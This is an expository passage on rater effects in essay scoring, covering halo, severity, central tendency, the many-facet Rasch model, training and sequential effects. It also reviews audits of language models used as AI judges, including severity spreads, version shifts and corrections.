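Downey, Lahey and Saal asked police sergeants to rate their subordinates on two kinds of form, a graphic scale and a mixed standard scale. On a graphic scale, the rater marks a position between low and high. On a mixed standard scale, the rater reads examples of good, average and poor performance, listed out of order, and says whether the person is better than, equal to or worse than each one.

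Whether the graphic or the mixed scale produced better ratings depended on how the researchers measured the errors. The graphic scale had less halo when they measured it by the correlations between dimensions, but the mixed scale had less when they used the spread of each person's scores across dimensions. A third index showed no difference. The mixed scale's average rating was also closer to the midpoint, which counted as less leniency but more central tendency.

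Saal and colleagues recommend having several raters rate several people on several dimensions, then examining the level, spread and correlations of the ratings together. They add that textbooks usually describe these errors as habits of an individual rater, while nearly all the statistics pool several raters. A few raters may be responsible for most of the halo in a group's ratings.

### The many-facet Rasch model

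A rater's average says little until one knows which essays the rater scored. The many-facet Rasch model, which Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, credits to Linacre's work of 1989, deals with this by estimating the quality of the essays and the severity of the raters at the same time. For any two adjacent scores, such as 1 and 2, the model is

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = Q - S - D - T_k$$

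Here $P_k$ is the chance of the higher score and $P_{k-1}$ the chance of the lower one. $Q$ is the quality of the essay, $S$ the severity of the rater and $D$ the difficulty of the criterion. The step threshold $T_k$ allows some steps on the scale to be harder to reach than others. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a value of 0 means the two scores are equally likely.

Take an essay of quality 0.5, with criterion difficulty and threshold both zero. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, the right side is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The chance of the higher score, if the rater gives one of the two, is

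$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5}} \approx 0.82$$

For the same essay and a strict rater with a severity of +1, the right side is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the chance falls to about 38%.

Each criterion in the library rubric has three levels, so it needs two thresholds. Suppose they are −1 for the step from 0 to 1 and +1 for the step from 1 to 2, and the essay's quality is still 0.5.

| Rater's severity | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Average score |
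|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 3% | 37% | 60% | 1.57 |
| 0 | 12% | 55% | 33% | 1.21 |
| +1 (strict) | 33% | 55% | 12% | 0.79 |

If all four criteria work this way, the pupil can expect 6.3 points out of 8 from the lenient rater and 3.2 from the strict one.

Some versions of the model give each rater separate thresholds, which can reveal central tendency. If a rater of severity 0 has thresholds of −2 and +2, the chance of a 1 rises from 55% to 77%. That rater needs a much worse essay to give a 0 and a much better one to give a 2.

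The software can estimate all these numbers only if the raters' work overlaps. If Ann scores one pile of essays and Ben scores another, and nobody scores essays from both, Ann's lower average could mean that she is stricter or that her pile was worse. The overlap can be indirect. If Carla scores some of Ann's essays and some of Ben's, the software can compare Ann with Ben through Carla. It can then estimate what score each essay would have received from a rater of average severity.

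The model can also help detect halo. Once it has estimated quality, severity and difficulty, it predicts an average score for each rater on each criterion of each essay. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. Suppose the model predicts 1.2 for support and 1.4 for language, and Ann gives 2 for both. Her residuals are +0.8 and +0.6. If her residuals for the two criteria rise and fall together across many essays, she may be scoring by overall impression.

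Sunkavalli uses this kind of analysis, citing Myford and Wolfe's 2003 and 2004 papers. Sunkavalli also lists Engelhard's 1994 work among the studies that established these effects in human essay raters. The same tools revealed large differences in severity between models used as AI judges.

Residuals are better evidence of halo than plain correlations because the model already accounts for good essays scoring well on everything. But it accounts for only one kind of quality, so if spelling and punctuation are more closely related to each other than to argument, their residuals will correlate even without halo. If all the raters share the same halo, it will mostly become part of the essays' estimated quality and won't show in the residuals. Severity that all the raters share will also go undetected unless the programme includes essays with scores agreed by somebody else.

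The model also assumes that a strict rater is equally strict about everything, and the readers of 1961 were not. Subtracting each reader's severity would not have changed the correlations between them, because correlations stay the same when all of a reader's grades move up or down by the same amount. Adjusting for strictness is not enough when one reader cares mostly about ideas and another mostly about mechanics. Analysts can look for such readers by checking whose scores fit the model badly or who is unexpectedly harsh on one criterion, but the testing programme must then decide what to do about them.

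### What training can change

Testing programmes try to reduce these effects by training raters before they score and, as Zhang notes, by retraining them later if necessary.

Language testers often claim that training makes raters more consistent with themselves but leaves some of them stricter than others. A proper test would have the same raters score comparable essays before and after training, and would include a comparison group that practised without training. The Rasch model could then estimate changes in severity separately from changes in consistency. The analysis should include raters who failed certification, because removing the strictest and most lenient raters would reduce the variation in severity even if the training changed nobody.

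Individual raters may differ in severity even when the average difference between two sets of scores is small. In the ASAP collection of school essays, two trained raters scored each essay, and Sunkavalli reports that the two differed in severity by only about 1% of the score range. But if many people took turns as the first and second rater, strict and lenient individuals would appear in both groups and largely cancel out.

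Training should also have some effect on severity. A rubric phrase such as "errors slow the reader down" doesn't specify how many errors a rater should tolerate. Training that consists mainly of discussing the rubric's wording may therefore help raters look for the same things while they still apply different standards. Anchor essays, which have agreed scores, give raters a common standard to compare against. Practice on them should bring raters' standards closer together, at least while the examples are fresh in their minds.

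If raters still differ in severity after training, the differences may be manageable. Suppose a strict rater gives every essay exactly two points fewer than a lenient one. With a pass mark of 5 out of 8, every essay that the lenient rater scores at 5 or 6 would fail with the strict rater. Because the difference is always the same, the programme can remove this unfairness by adding two points to the strict rater's scores. This correction doesn't work for a rater who is strict with some essays and lenient with others for no discernible reason. Programmes that don't adjust scores benefit less when training makes raters more consistent, because a candidate's result still depends on who marked the essay.

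Saal and colleagues cite data from Borman (1975) suggesting that raters who had learned to avoid halo agreed less with one another but gave a more accurate picture of people's separate strengths and weaknesses. This could happen if the raters had previously shared a general impression, because judging each criterion separately would remove that source of agreement. Someone who evaluated the training only by rater agreement would wrongly conclude that it had made the ratings worse.

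The type of training also matters. Rater error training warns raters about halo, leniency and similar errors. A rater can respond to the warning just by varying the scores, for example by giving an essay a 1 for language because it already has 2s for everything else. That removes the sign of halo without improving the judgement. Frame-of-reference training instead has raters practise on examples whose scores experts have agreed on, and explains the reasons for those scores. The raters learn a common standard, and how much their scores should vary depends on the work they are scoring.

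Monitoring can encourage central tendency. Suppose a programme uses a four-point holistic scale and investigates only when two raters differ by more than one point. A cautious rater can give a 2 to every essay that looks below average and a 3 to the rest. The programme will investigate only if the second rater gives a 1 to an essay that got a 3, or a 4 to one that got a 2. The cautious rater will look reliable but will never give the best essays full marks.

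### When disagreement is worth keeping

Many English teachers have distrusted efforts to make readers agree. Brown, in *What We Know Now and How We Could Know More About Writing*, wrote that few of them are comfortable with the "precision and icy objectivity" that the word "measurement" suggests. Haswell reports that several scholars, including his earlier self, have criticised the 1961 study as reductive. One of them, Bob Broad, charged that it "set out to simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing.

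Some differences between readers may be legitimate, and forcing readers to agree can hide them. Suppose two readers who care about ideas give a paper an 8, and two who care about mechanics give it a 2. The average is 5, the same as for a paper that all four found mediocre. A college looking for original thinkers would want to tell the two papers apart. If trainers had first persuaded all four readers to weigh ideas and mechanics the same way, the first paper might have received four 5s, and nobody could have seen the difference from the scores.

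Some research on ratings also supports the objection. Saal and colleagues quote a 1959 paper by Buckner whose data suggested that high agreement doesn't necessarily make ratings valid or predictive, and that ratings may predict better when raters disagree. Two supervisors who see an employee in different situations may both be right, and making them agree would lose what one of them knows.

But candidates usually can't choose their reader. If a college gives each paper to one person, a pupil with good ideas and poor spelling gets an 8 or a 2 by luck. Even legitimate differences between readers are unfair to candidates when a single score decides who gets in. The objection is therefore a much better argument for using several readers, or reporting several scores, than for letting a lone reader follow a private standard.

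Haswell partly defends Diederich along these lines. The scale Diederich published in 1966 had eight five-point criteria and a weighted total, and researchers used it for more than two decades. According to Haswell, Diederich meant it as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers resolve their differences, not as a way to stamp a single score on a paper, and he contrasted it with the "blur" of general-impression scoring. In an earlier report, Diederich had dismissed the whole system of course marks and asked for folders of evidence about each pupil's growth.

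A common vocabulary helps teachers find out why their scores differ. If one gives an essay 2 for organisation and another gives it 5, they can reread it together. They may find that one of them missed a paragraph, which is an error they can correct. Or both may have read the essay carefully and disagree about whether it should announce its argument at the start. More training might get them to give the same score, but someone would first have to decide which of them was right, and that depends on what the examination is supposed to measure.

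## Twelve language models audited as essay raters

The standard tests for severity, halo and overuse of the middle of the scale work on any rater who has given enough scores. In August 2026 Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, published results from running these tests on twelve language models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen.

The models scored 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination. The ENEM gives 0 to 200 points on each of five criteria, in steps of 40. The other 1,400 were English essays from four tasks in the ASAP collection. Each model scored each essay three times, except that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did not score the English essays because it became unavailable before that scoring began. The audit took 110,571 requests and cost about $460.

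Each of the twelve language models scored every essay three times, which no examination board could ask of human raters. Human raters usually score different essays, so the Rasch model has to estimate each rater's strictness from the essays they have in common. Because the language models all scored the same essays, plain averages are enough to compare them, and the averages rank them in the same order as the Rasch estimates.

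Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. This practice, called preregistration, stops a researcher from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking one. Readers have to take the timing partly on trust, because the record of when the plan became final is in the author's files and the public copy appeared after the data collection. The audit is also a preprint by a single author. In its favour, it reports that several of its predictions failed.

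### A spread of 219 points

On average, the most lenient model scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human score, and the strictest scored them 189 points below it. The table shows six of the twelve models. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference, across essays, between the human score and the average of the model's three scores.

| AI judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Typical error |
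|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | 170 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | 216 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | 243 |

All twelve correlations lie between .47 and .56. A developer who chose a judge by correlation would see almost no difference between Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6, although their scores differ by an average of 44 points on every criterion, more than a full step on the scale.

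Correlation ignores severity in AI judges for the same reason as in human readers. It uses only each score's distance from that rater's own average:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

If a judge takes 189 points off every essay, its average also falls by 189, so each score stays the same distance from the average and $r$ doesn't change.

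Some other agreement statistics do change with severity. Quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, falls when two raters' averages move apart, but it doesn't show which rater scored higher. Llama 3.3 and its successor, Llama 4 Maverick, both had a kappa of .38, though one averaged 30 points above the human average and the other 40 points below it.

The human scores for the Portuguese essays are a weak reference. They come from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and the collection gives one set of scores per essay without identifying who assigned them. Perhaps the websites' graders are generous, and Sonnet 4.6's scores are closer to an official examiner's. The 219-point spread doesn't depend on the human scores, because it is the difference between two models' scores. Sunkavalli got the same spread after replacing the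 human reference with the average of all the models' scores.

Unreliable human scores also lower every correlation with them. On the ASAP essays, the best models correlated at .51 to .69 with one of the two human scores, while the second human score correlated with the first at .62 to .77. On one of the four tasks, the best model's correlation was higher than the second human's.

### The two extreme judges in the Rasch model

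On the Rasch scale, Llama 3.3 has a severity of −0.38 and Sonnet 4.6 a severity of +2.34, with the human scores at zero. Take an essay of quality 1, and set the criterion's difficulty and the threshold to zero. For Llama 3.3 the log-odds of the higher of two adjacent scores are 1 + 0.38 = 1.38, and for Sonnet 4.6 they are 1 − 2.34 = −1.34. If the judge gives one of those two scores, the chances of the higher one are

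$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.38}} \approx 0.80 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{1.34}} \approx 0.21$$

In this statistical model, the odds differ by a factor of $e^{2.72}$, or about 15, for every essay and every step on the scale. An essay of quality 3 would have a 66% chance of getting the higher score from Sonnet 4.6, which is still below the 80% chance that the much weaker essay has with Llama 3.3.

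These probabilities are best treated as illustrative. The statistical model assumes that a judge's five scores for an essay are independent once quality and severity are known, but the fit statistics show that the scores are much more correlated than that. Sunkavalli therefore treats the model as a description and checks each conclusion about severity against the raw averages.

### How far apart human raters are

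Trained people gave each ASAP essay two scores, and the two sets of scores differed in average severity by only about 1% of the score range. The strictest and most lenient models were 15% to 33% apart, depending on the task. Comparing the extremes of eleven models with a single pair of people is unfair, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The standard deviation of the models' severity was about 8 to 15 times the one estimated from the human gap.

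That ratio assumes each column of human scores came from one person. Sunkavalli describes the scorers as two independent trained raters but gives no evidence on whether each column came from one reader or a pool. If 20 readers shared each column equally and at random, the spread between column averages would be smaller than the spread between readers by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5. Correcting for this would lower the ratios to roughly between 2 and 3, so the models would still differ more than the people.

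Other studies have found smaller differences between models. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) found that AI raters differed less in average strictness than human raters did. The AI scores were still less reliable, because they varied more with the particular combination of writer, task and rater. With two writing tasks and two raters, the reliability coefficient was .71 for models and .81 for people. Jiao, Song and Lee, in *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, reported relatively small rater effects for ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but warned that their sample was too small to rank the models. In *Judging the Judges*, an April 2026 conference paper on an English language arts assessment, the AI scores were as strict overall as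 a human expert's.

These results can all be true, because a model's severity varies with the essays and the prompt. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge of the Portuguese essays, but it scored the English ones below the human raters by 19% of the score range. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones on the same Portuguese essays, some models became stricter by as much as 0.79 of a human standard deviation and others became more lenient by up to 0.41. Rewording the rubric barely changed the models' order of severity on the Portuguese essays (a Kendall tau of .89) but changed it much more on the English ones (.56).

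What counts as strict also depends on the task. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) placed language models on a Rasch scale that 11,143 people had helped to build by rating hateful comments. On this scale, a more severe rater is less likely to call a given comment hateful. Across 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be more severe, with a correlation of .52.

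### Weak essays up, strong essays down

On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it.

Some of this would happen even with perfect judges. An essay gets into the top fifth partly by being good and partly by having had a generous marker, so a second score will tend to be lower, and the reverse is true at the bottom. Sunkavalli avoided this problem with the ASAP essays by grouping them by one human score and comparing the models with the other, whose errors hadn't affected the grouping. On two of the four tasks, all eleven models still became harsher as the essays improved. On a third there was no such pattern, and on the fourth, a long narrative, it reversed. The Portuguese figures are therefore probably too large, and nobody should assume that a judge compresses the scale on a given task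 without checking.

The clearest evidence of central tendency comes from medicine. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) had language models score clock drawings, a quick test for cognitive impairment, from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings whose correct score was 0. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. It did use the top score elsewhere, giving a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4.

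Errors at the ends of a scale can only go inwards, so some of this pattern is unavoidable. To account for that, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on scored clocks. Errors towards the centre made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the trained model's. Yet GPT-5 came within one point of the correct score 92% of the time, and the trained model 91%. A clinic that checked only that figure would miss the problem, which affects the drawings that matter most for screening.

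AI judges don't always bunch their scores. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark student work at Durham University. The models' marks were more spread out than the human markers' on physics essays (a standard deviation of 11.0 against 6.1) but less spread out on scientific plots (15.0 against 21.8 percentage points).

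Judges can also skip the middle of a scale. Sachdeva and Boudol examined the Rasch thresholds for nine models that answered questions such as whether a comment calls for violence on a five-point scale. Each threshold should be higher than the one before, so that "strongly agree" takes a more extreme comment than "agree". For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were in no consistent order, so some of the intermediate answers were never the most likely choice for any comment. The models still agreed well with one another on violence (a Krippendorff's alpha of .758, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their answers carried less information about degree than a five-point scale would suggest. People had trouble with the five-point genocide question too, and the original test's creators had already reduced it to two answers.

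### When the judge changes version

A developer who keeps the same rubric and essays may get different scores after a model update. All five version changes in the audit shifted severity by more than chance would explain.

| Change | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
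| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, its writing scores would fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, even if the writing had not changed. A benchmark would have the same problem if it compared this year's models, scored by a new judge, with last year's scores from an older one. A judge's severity does not affect a ranking if it is constant and the same judge scores everyone.

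Sunkavalli had predicted that these shifts would be silent, with severity changing while agreement with the human scores stayed the same. But in four of the five cases agreement clearly changed too, so a developer who tracked it would have had some warning.

All the models ran on one platform, Amazon Bedrock, so the audit can't separate shifts caused by a model from shifts caused by the software that runs it. The audit also limited every reply to 100 tokens (short pieces of text), too few for a judge to reason before scoring. Newer models have since replaced several of those in the audit, and the table is a good reason not to apply the old severity figures to them.

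### Why asking again doesn't help much

Language models can give the same essay a different score each time, so developers often average several scores. Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance in the Portuguese scores, measured in squared points, shows what averaging can and cannot fix.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 13,716 |
| Differences between topics | 836 |
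| Judges' overall severity | 4,048 |
| Judges' severity on particular topics | 245 |
| Judges' disagreements about particular essays | 3,471 |
| The same judge scoring the same essay again | 1,877 |

Dependability, in the sense of one judge agreeing with itself, compares the first row with the last. With $k$ repetitions it is

$$\phi(k) = \frac{13{,}716}{13{,}716 + 1{,}877/k}$$

This gives .88 for one score and .96 for the average of three. Individually, nine of the twelve models reached .80 with a single score, and the other three reached it with two.

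Averaging repeated scores from one judge divides only the 1,877 by the number of scores. The three rows for differences between judges add up to 7,764, and they stay the same however often one judge scores the essay. Based on these figures, a single score from one judge typically lies about 98 points from the average of a large panel of such judges. Averaging three scores from the same judge reduces that to 92 points, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it only to 88.

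Much of the inconsistency also came from Sunkavalli's choice of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Sunkavalli used 0.7, a typical value. Setting it to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repetitions, depending on the model, and changed average severity by no more than 9 points.

Sunkavalli predicted that the best AI judge would score essays at least as close to a human's score as a second human did. On the ASAP essays, this held narrowly on one of the four tasks, the long narrative. On another task, the best judge's typical error was 3.54 points, compared with 1.88 for the second human. Both predictions about repetition used the same scores, and only the one about consistency held.

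### A halo result that reversed

The preregistered plan also included a prediction that AI judges would show more halo than trained people, by a gap of more than .10. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between a rater's residuals on different criteria. It averaged .264 for the twelve models on the Portuguese essays. The human baseline came from the two ASAP tasks whose raters had scored separate traits. Halo was between 0 and .07 on one task and .26 on the other, for a combined baseline of .148. The gap was therefore .116, and the prediction passed by .016.

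But the models had scored Portuguese essays on five criteria, and the people had scored English essays on different ones. So Sunkavalli collected another 7,700 scores by having the models rate the same English essays on the same traits as the people. The result reversed, with the models typically showing less halo than the people. On the first of the two English tasks, the models' median halo was .19, compared with .36 and .47 for the two human raters. On the second, it was .37, compared with .53 and .59. No model showed more halo than the higher of the two human raters on either task.

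The human raters' own halo rose from between 0 and .26 to between .36 and .59 when the calculation included the models, although the human scores hadn't changed. This is probably because eleven language models outweigh two people when the Rasch model estimates how good an essay is. If both people rate an essay higher than the language models do, their residuals will be high on every trait. This looks like halo, but it may be an honest disagreement about the essay. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the people, just as the first may have been unfair to the language models.

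Sunkavalli considers the question open until someone preregisters a comparison on the same essays. Sunkavalli also admits that the extra check was done only after the first result was known, and that a result in the other direction might never have been checked.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Sunkavalli tested several remedies, none of them in the preregistered plan. The simplest is to have people score some anchor essays, calculate the average difference between their scores and the judge's, and shift all the judge's scores by that amount. Without correction, the average model's typical error on new Portuguese essays was 191 points. Ten anchor essays reduced it to 167, thirty to 162 and a hundred to 160.

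The improvement stops there because severity is only part of the error. A squared typical error is the squared average difference plus whatever remains. For Sonnet 4.6 the remainder is

$$\sqrt{243^2 - 189^2} \approx 153$$

and for Llama 3.3 it is $\sqrt{183^2-30^2} \approx 181$. With severity removed, the strictest judge is more accurate than the most lenient one. A developer who had rejected Sonnet 4.6 for its harshness would have given up the better judge to avoid a fault that subtraction can fix.

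A correction that also stretched or squeezed the scale reduced the average error to 154, though the difference was too small to be sure of. A more flexible correction, which matched the whole distribution of scores, did worse than the simple offset, probably because a hundred essays are too few to estimate it.

Even after correction with a hundred anchors, Nova Lite's scores put about a quarter of the essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600. Before correction, 56% of all the essays failed even though the human score passed them. Correction cut these wrongful failures to 10%, but another 16% of the essays now passed wrongly. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the audited models should make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

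A developer can catch version changes by having the old and new versions score the same anchor essays and testing whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, this test had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five changes. If the difference between versions has a standard deviation of 75 points across essays, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 17, so a shift of 133 points is unmistakable but one of 19 could easily be chance. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about a hundred essays.

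To try to reduce halo, Sunkavalli asked for each criterion's score in a separate request. The median residual correlation among the six cheapest models fell from .31 to .16, and the correlation fell in five of the six. This supports benchmarks that show the judge one criterion at a time, though they need more requests. It doesn't yet show that the separate scores are more accurate, because separate requests may also add separate random errors, which lower correlations by themselves.

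### Scored examples in the prompt

Putting scored examples in an AI judge's prompt is the nearest equivalent to training it on anchor essays, and Yeadon and colleagues tried this at Durham. Five people and five models marked scripts out of 100. Each script contained five short physics essays. The models first had only general instructions, then also the marking guidance, and in a third condition the guidance plus five scripts with their average human marks, chosen to range from weak to strong. The figures below cover the other 55 scripts, except that the first three rows of averages and spreads also include the five examples.

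| | Average mark | Spread (standard deviation) | Committee's average error | Committee's rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | | |
| Models, instructions only | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | .09 |
| Models with guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −.04 |
| Models with guidance and examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | .03 |

The committee's mark is the average of the five models' marks. Written guidance barely changed the results. The examples removed nearly all the severity and cut the error by three-quarters, but the models were no better at identifying the best scripts.

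An error of 3.2 marks is less impressive than it looks beside the average difference of 6.8 between two human markers. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that giving every script a 66 would have produced an average error of about 2.3. A constant mark would do this well because the human markers hardly agreed on the order of the scripts (an average rank correlation of .054), so the average of five markers' scores varies little from script to script.

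The study also couldn't have detected much improvement in ranking. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of the five human marks has a reliability of about .15, so even a perfect judge of the scripts' quality could be expected to correlate with that average at only about .39. The study is therefore good evidence that examples correct severity, but very weak evidence about whether they improve judgement.

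Examples helped with the clock drawings, which had a more reliable standard. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 thirty scored drawings, five for each score, its average error fell from 0.67 to 0.56. It still tended towards middle scores, but less than before. It correctly scored 52% of the drawings that deserved a 5, up from 22%, but only 41% of those that deserved a 0, up from 35%.

In both studies, the examples helped the models most with where to place scores on the scale. The usual claim about people is the reverse, that training does more for their consistency than for their severity. The developer also has to include the examples in every request, because a model doesn't retain them from one request to the next.

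It matters who scored the examples. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method in which the model scores an example itself and is then given that score when judging other answers. This might make its scores steadier, but it can't bring them closer to a human standard, because no human score is involved.

### Hard cases for people and for models

Correcting severity and scale still leaves disagreements about particular pieces of work. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether people and AI judges find the same cases hard. They used 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, which eight people had rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen fairly small open-weight models rated the summaries on the same scale. The study doesn't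 report each model's severity, so it can't confirm or contradict the spread in severity in the essay audit.

Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to the human raters and another to the AI judges, then measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion differed from the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts that three raters will give a summary 3, 4 and 4 for coherence, and they give it 5, 2 and 4. The average difference is (2 + 2 + 0) / 3, or about 1.3 points. A large difference means that the raters found the case hard for reasons other than the summary's quality or their own strictness.

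The human raters and the models agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a rank correlation of .37. This rose to .69 when the comparison included only the three expert human raters and the seven largest models. Agreement about which cases were hard was close to zero, at .09 in both comparisons. Chance will account for some of this low agreement, since each human figure is based on at most eight ratings.

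The differences between criteria are unlikely to be due to chance, though. With the median miss in each group as the line between easy and hard, 75% of the consistency judgements were hard for the models and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people. Checking a summary against its source may be difficult for small models, while people may have more varied ideas of what makes a text coherent.

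A developer could have people judge the cases that are easy for them but hard for the models. Cong and colleagues tried to predict those cases from features such as the length of the summary and the number of digits in it. Given one such case and one other, their method picked the right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

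## How the previous essay changes the next score

An essay's score can depend on what the rater read before it. In a contrast effect, an average essay scores lower after strong essays and higher after weak ones. In assimilation, the score moves towards the earlier scores. Suppose a library answer deserves 5 out of 8 and the rater has just given two other answers full marks. Contrast might lower its score to 4, while assimilation might raise it to 6. Both effects are construct-irrelevant variance, because pupils don't choose where their work lands in the pile. Both are easy to miss because the gains and losses largely cancel out in a shuffled pile, so the rater's average severity looks normal.

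### Contrast in experiments, assimilation in live marking

The early experiments on essays found contrast. According to the review in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017), college students in Hales and Tokar's (1975) experiment scored the same mediocre essays significantly higher after poor essays than after good ones. Hughes, Keeling and Tuck (1980, 1983) used a similar method with essays of moderate quality and reached similar conclusions. Daly and Dickson-Markman (1982) also found contrast.

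Comparing just those two sequences doesn't show which of them shifted the score. If an essay gets a 5 after poor essays and a 4 after good ones, the poor essays may have raised its score, the good ones may have lowered it, or both. Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context effects in performance appraisal*, argued that flaws in the standard design prevent clear conclusions. In their own experiment, 123 undergraduates rated a videotaped lecture of average quality after two good lectures, two poor ones or, as a baseline, none at all.

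In *Relatively speaking*, Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015) found that contrast affected both the scores and the comments of assessors in medical education. Contrast seems to have changed the assessors' impressions, because mere trouble turning an impression into a number should not have affected their comments.

Attali (2011) studied professional raters scoring a large standardised test and found assimilation, meaning that their scores tended towards the ones they had just given. The effect was smaller when more time passed between ratings.

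*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* found assimilation too, in an English examination that counted towards university entrance in a Chinese province. Over five days in 2011, 88 raters scored 67,500 short essays on a 20-point scale, and a computer distributed the essays at random. For each score, the researchers worked out how many of the rater's previous nine scores had been high, meaning 16 or more. They also adjusted for how well the pupil had done on other parts of the test. If $h$ of the previous nine scores were high, the next score rose by about

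$$1.79 \times \frac{h}{9}$$

compared with a run of nine that contained no high scores. Nine high scores in a row would add 1.79 points, or 40% of a standard deviation, but that happened only 0.2% of the time. A more ordinary difference, between one high score and four, was worth about 0.6 points. Raters varied a great deal. The estimated effect of nine high scores ranged from almost nothing to 4.5 points, and seven of the 88 raters showed no clear effect.

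These figures relate a rater's scores to the same rater's earlier scores, so changes in how strictly the rater scores could produce some of the pattern. A rater who is generous on Tuesday and strict on Thursday will give high scores close to other high scores, even if no essay affects the next one's score. Such drift occurred in an experiment described in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, where people's evaluations of randomly ordered short stories became more positive over two weeks. Hales and Tokar avoided this problem by choosing what came before the mediocre essays.

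### What could explain the conflict

The planted essays in the experiments were plainly good or poor, whereas in live marking most essays on a topic resemble one another. Some psychologists think that people assimilate things they see as similar and contrast things they see as different. At the 2004 Olympics, gymnasts' scores showed assimilation, with a partial correlation of .31 with the previous gymnast's score. But *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* found contrast at the 2012 and 2016 Games. It isn't obvious why judges would see gymnasts as more alike than divers, and unless someone measures similarity beforehand, the theory can explain either result.

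Training and routine may also explain the difference. Most of the raters in the early experiments were inexperienced and scored only a few essays. Attali suggested that professionals work almost automatically, which may leave them little energy for comparing one essay with another. The Chinese data don't fit this explanation well, because the more experienced raters there showed less assimilation. The time between ratings seems to affect the strength of assimilation, but it doesn't explain why assimilation would turn into contrast.

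Live marking can also produce contrast. Ramineni (2008) found it in scores from the United States medical licensing examination, using methods and predictors similar to those of the Chinese study.

The two kinds of study also measure different influences. The experimenters varied the quality of the earlier essays, while the studies of live marking tracked the scores the rater had given. A good essay could make the next one look worse, and at the same time writing down an 18 could make another 18 more likely. Examination boards that have two raters score each essay could test this by using the other rater's score as a separate measure of the previous essay's quality.

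### Precautions for human raters

In 1984, Hughes and Keeling tested whether giving raters model essays would prevent contrast. An essay still got higher marks after a poor one than after a good one, according to a bibliography's summary quoted in RayS's blog post *Research* (2011).

The evidence for other precautions is weaker. Longer gaps between ratings and greater rater experience are both associated with less assimilation in live marking, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to work slowly, so some other difference between the raters may be responsible.

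A second reader who gets the essays in a different order offers some protection, because the same essay is unlikely to follow a run of strong ones for both readers. Checking for large disagreements offers much less. The Chinese board called in a third rater when the first two differed by at least four points, but for a typical rater, even nine high scores in a row would shift the next score by less than two points.

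### When an AI judge has a previous essay

An AI judge that grades each answer in a separate call can't show contrast or assimilation, because its input contains nothing about the previous answer. These effects can occur only when answers share a context, such as when the developer asks the judge to compare two answers, grade a batch, or continue a conversation that contains earlier grading.

In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 students' reports on research papers, either independently or one after another in a conversation that kept the earlier grading. The history changed both the grades, significantly, and the ranking. On a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect, the independent grades agreed with the two sets of sequential grades at only .37 and .51, whereas repeated independent runs on the full set of 180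 reports had agreed at .67 or better. Independent grading also found five of the twelve reports that teaching assistants had marked low, compared with four and three for sequential grading, but that difference is too small to rely on.

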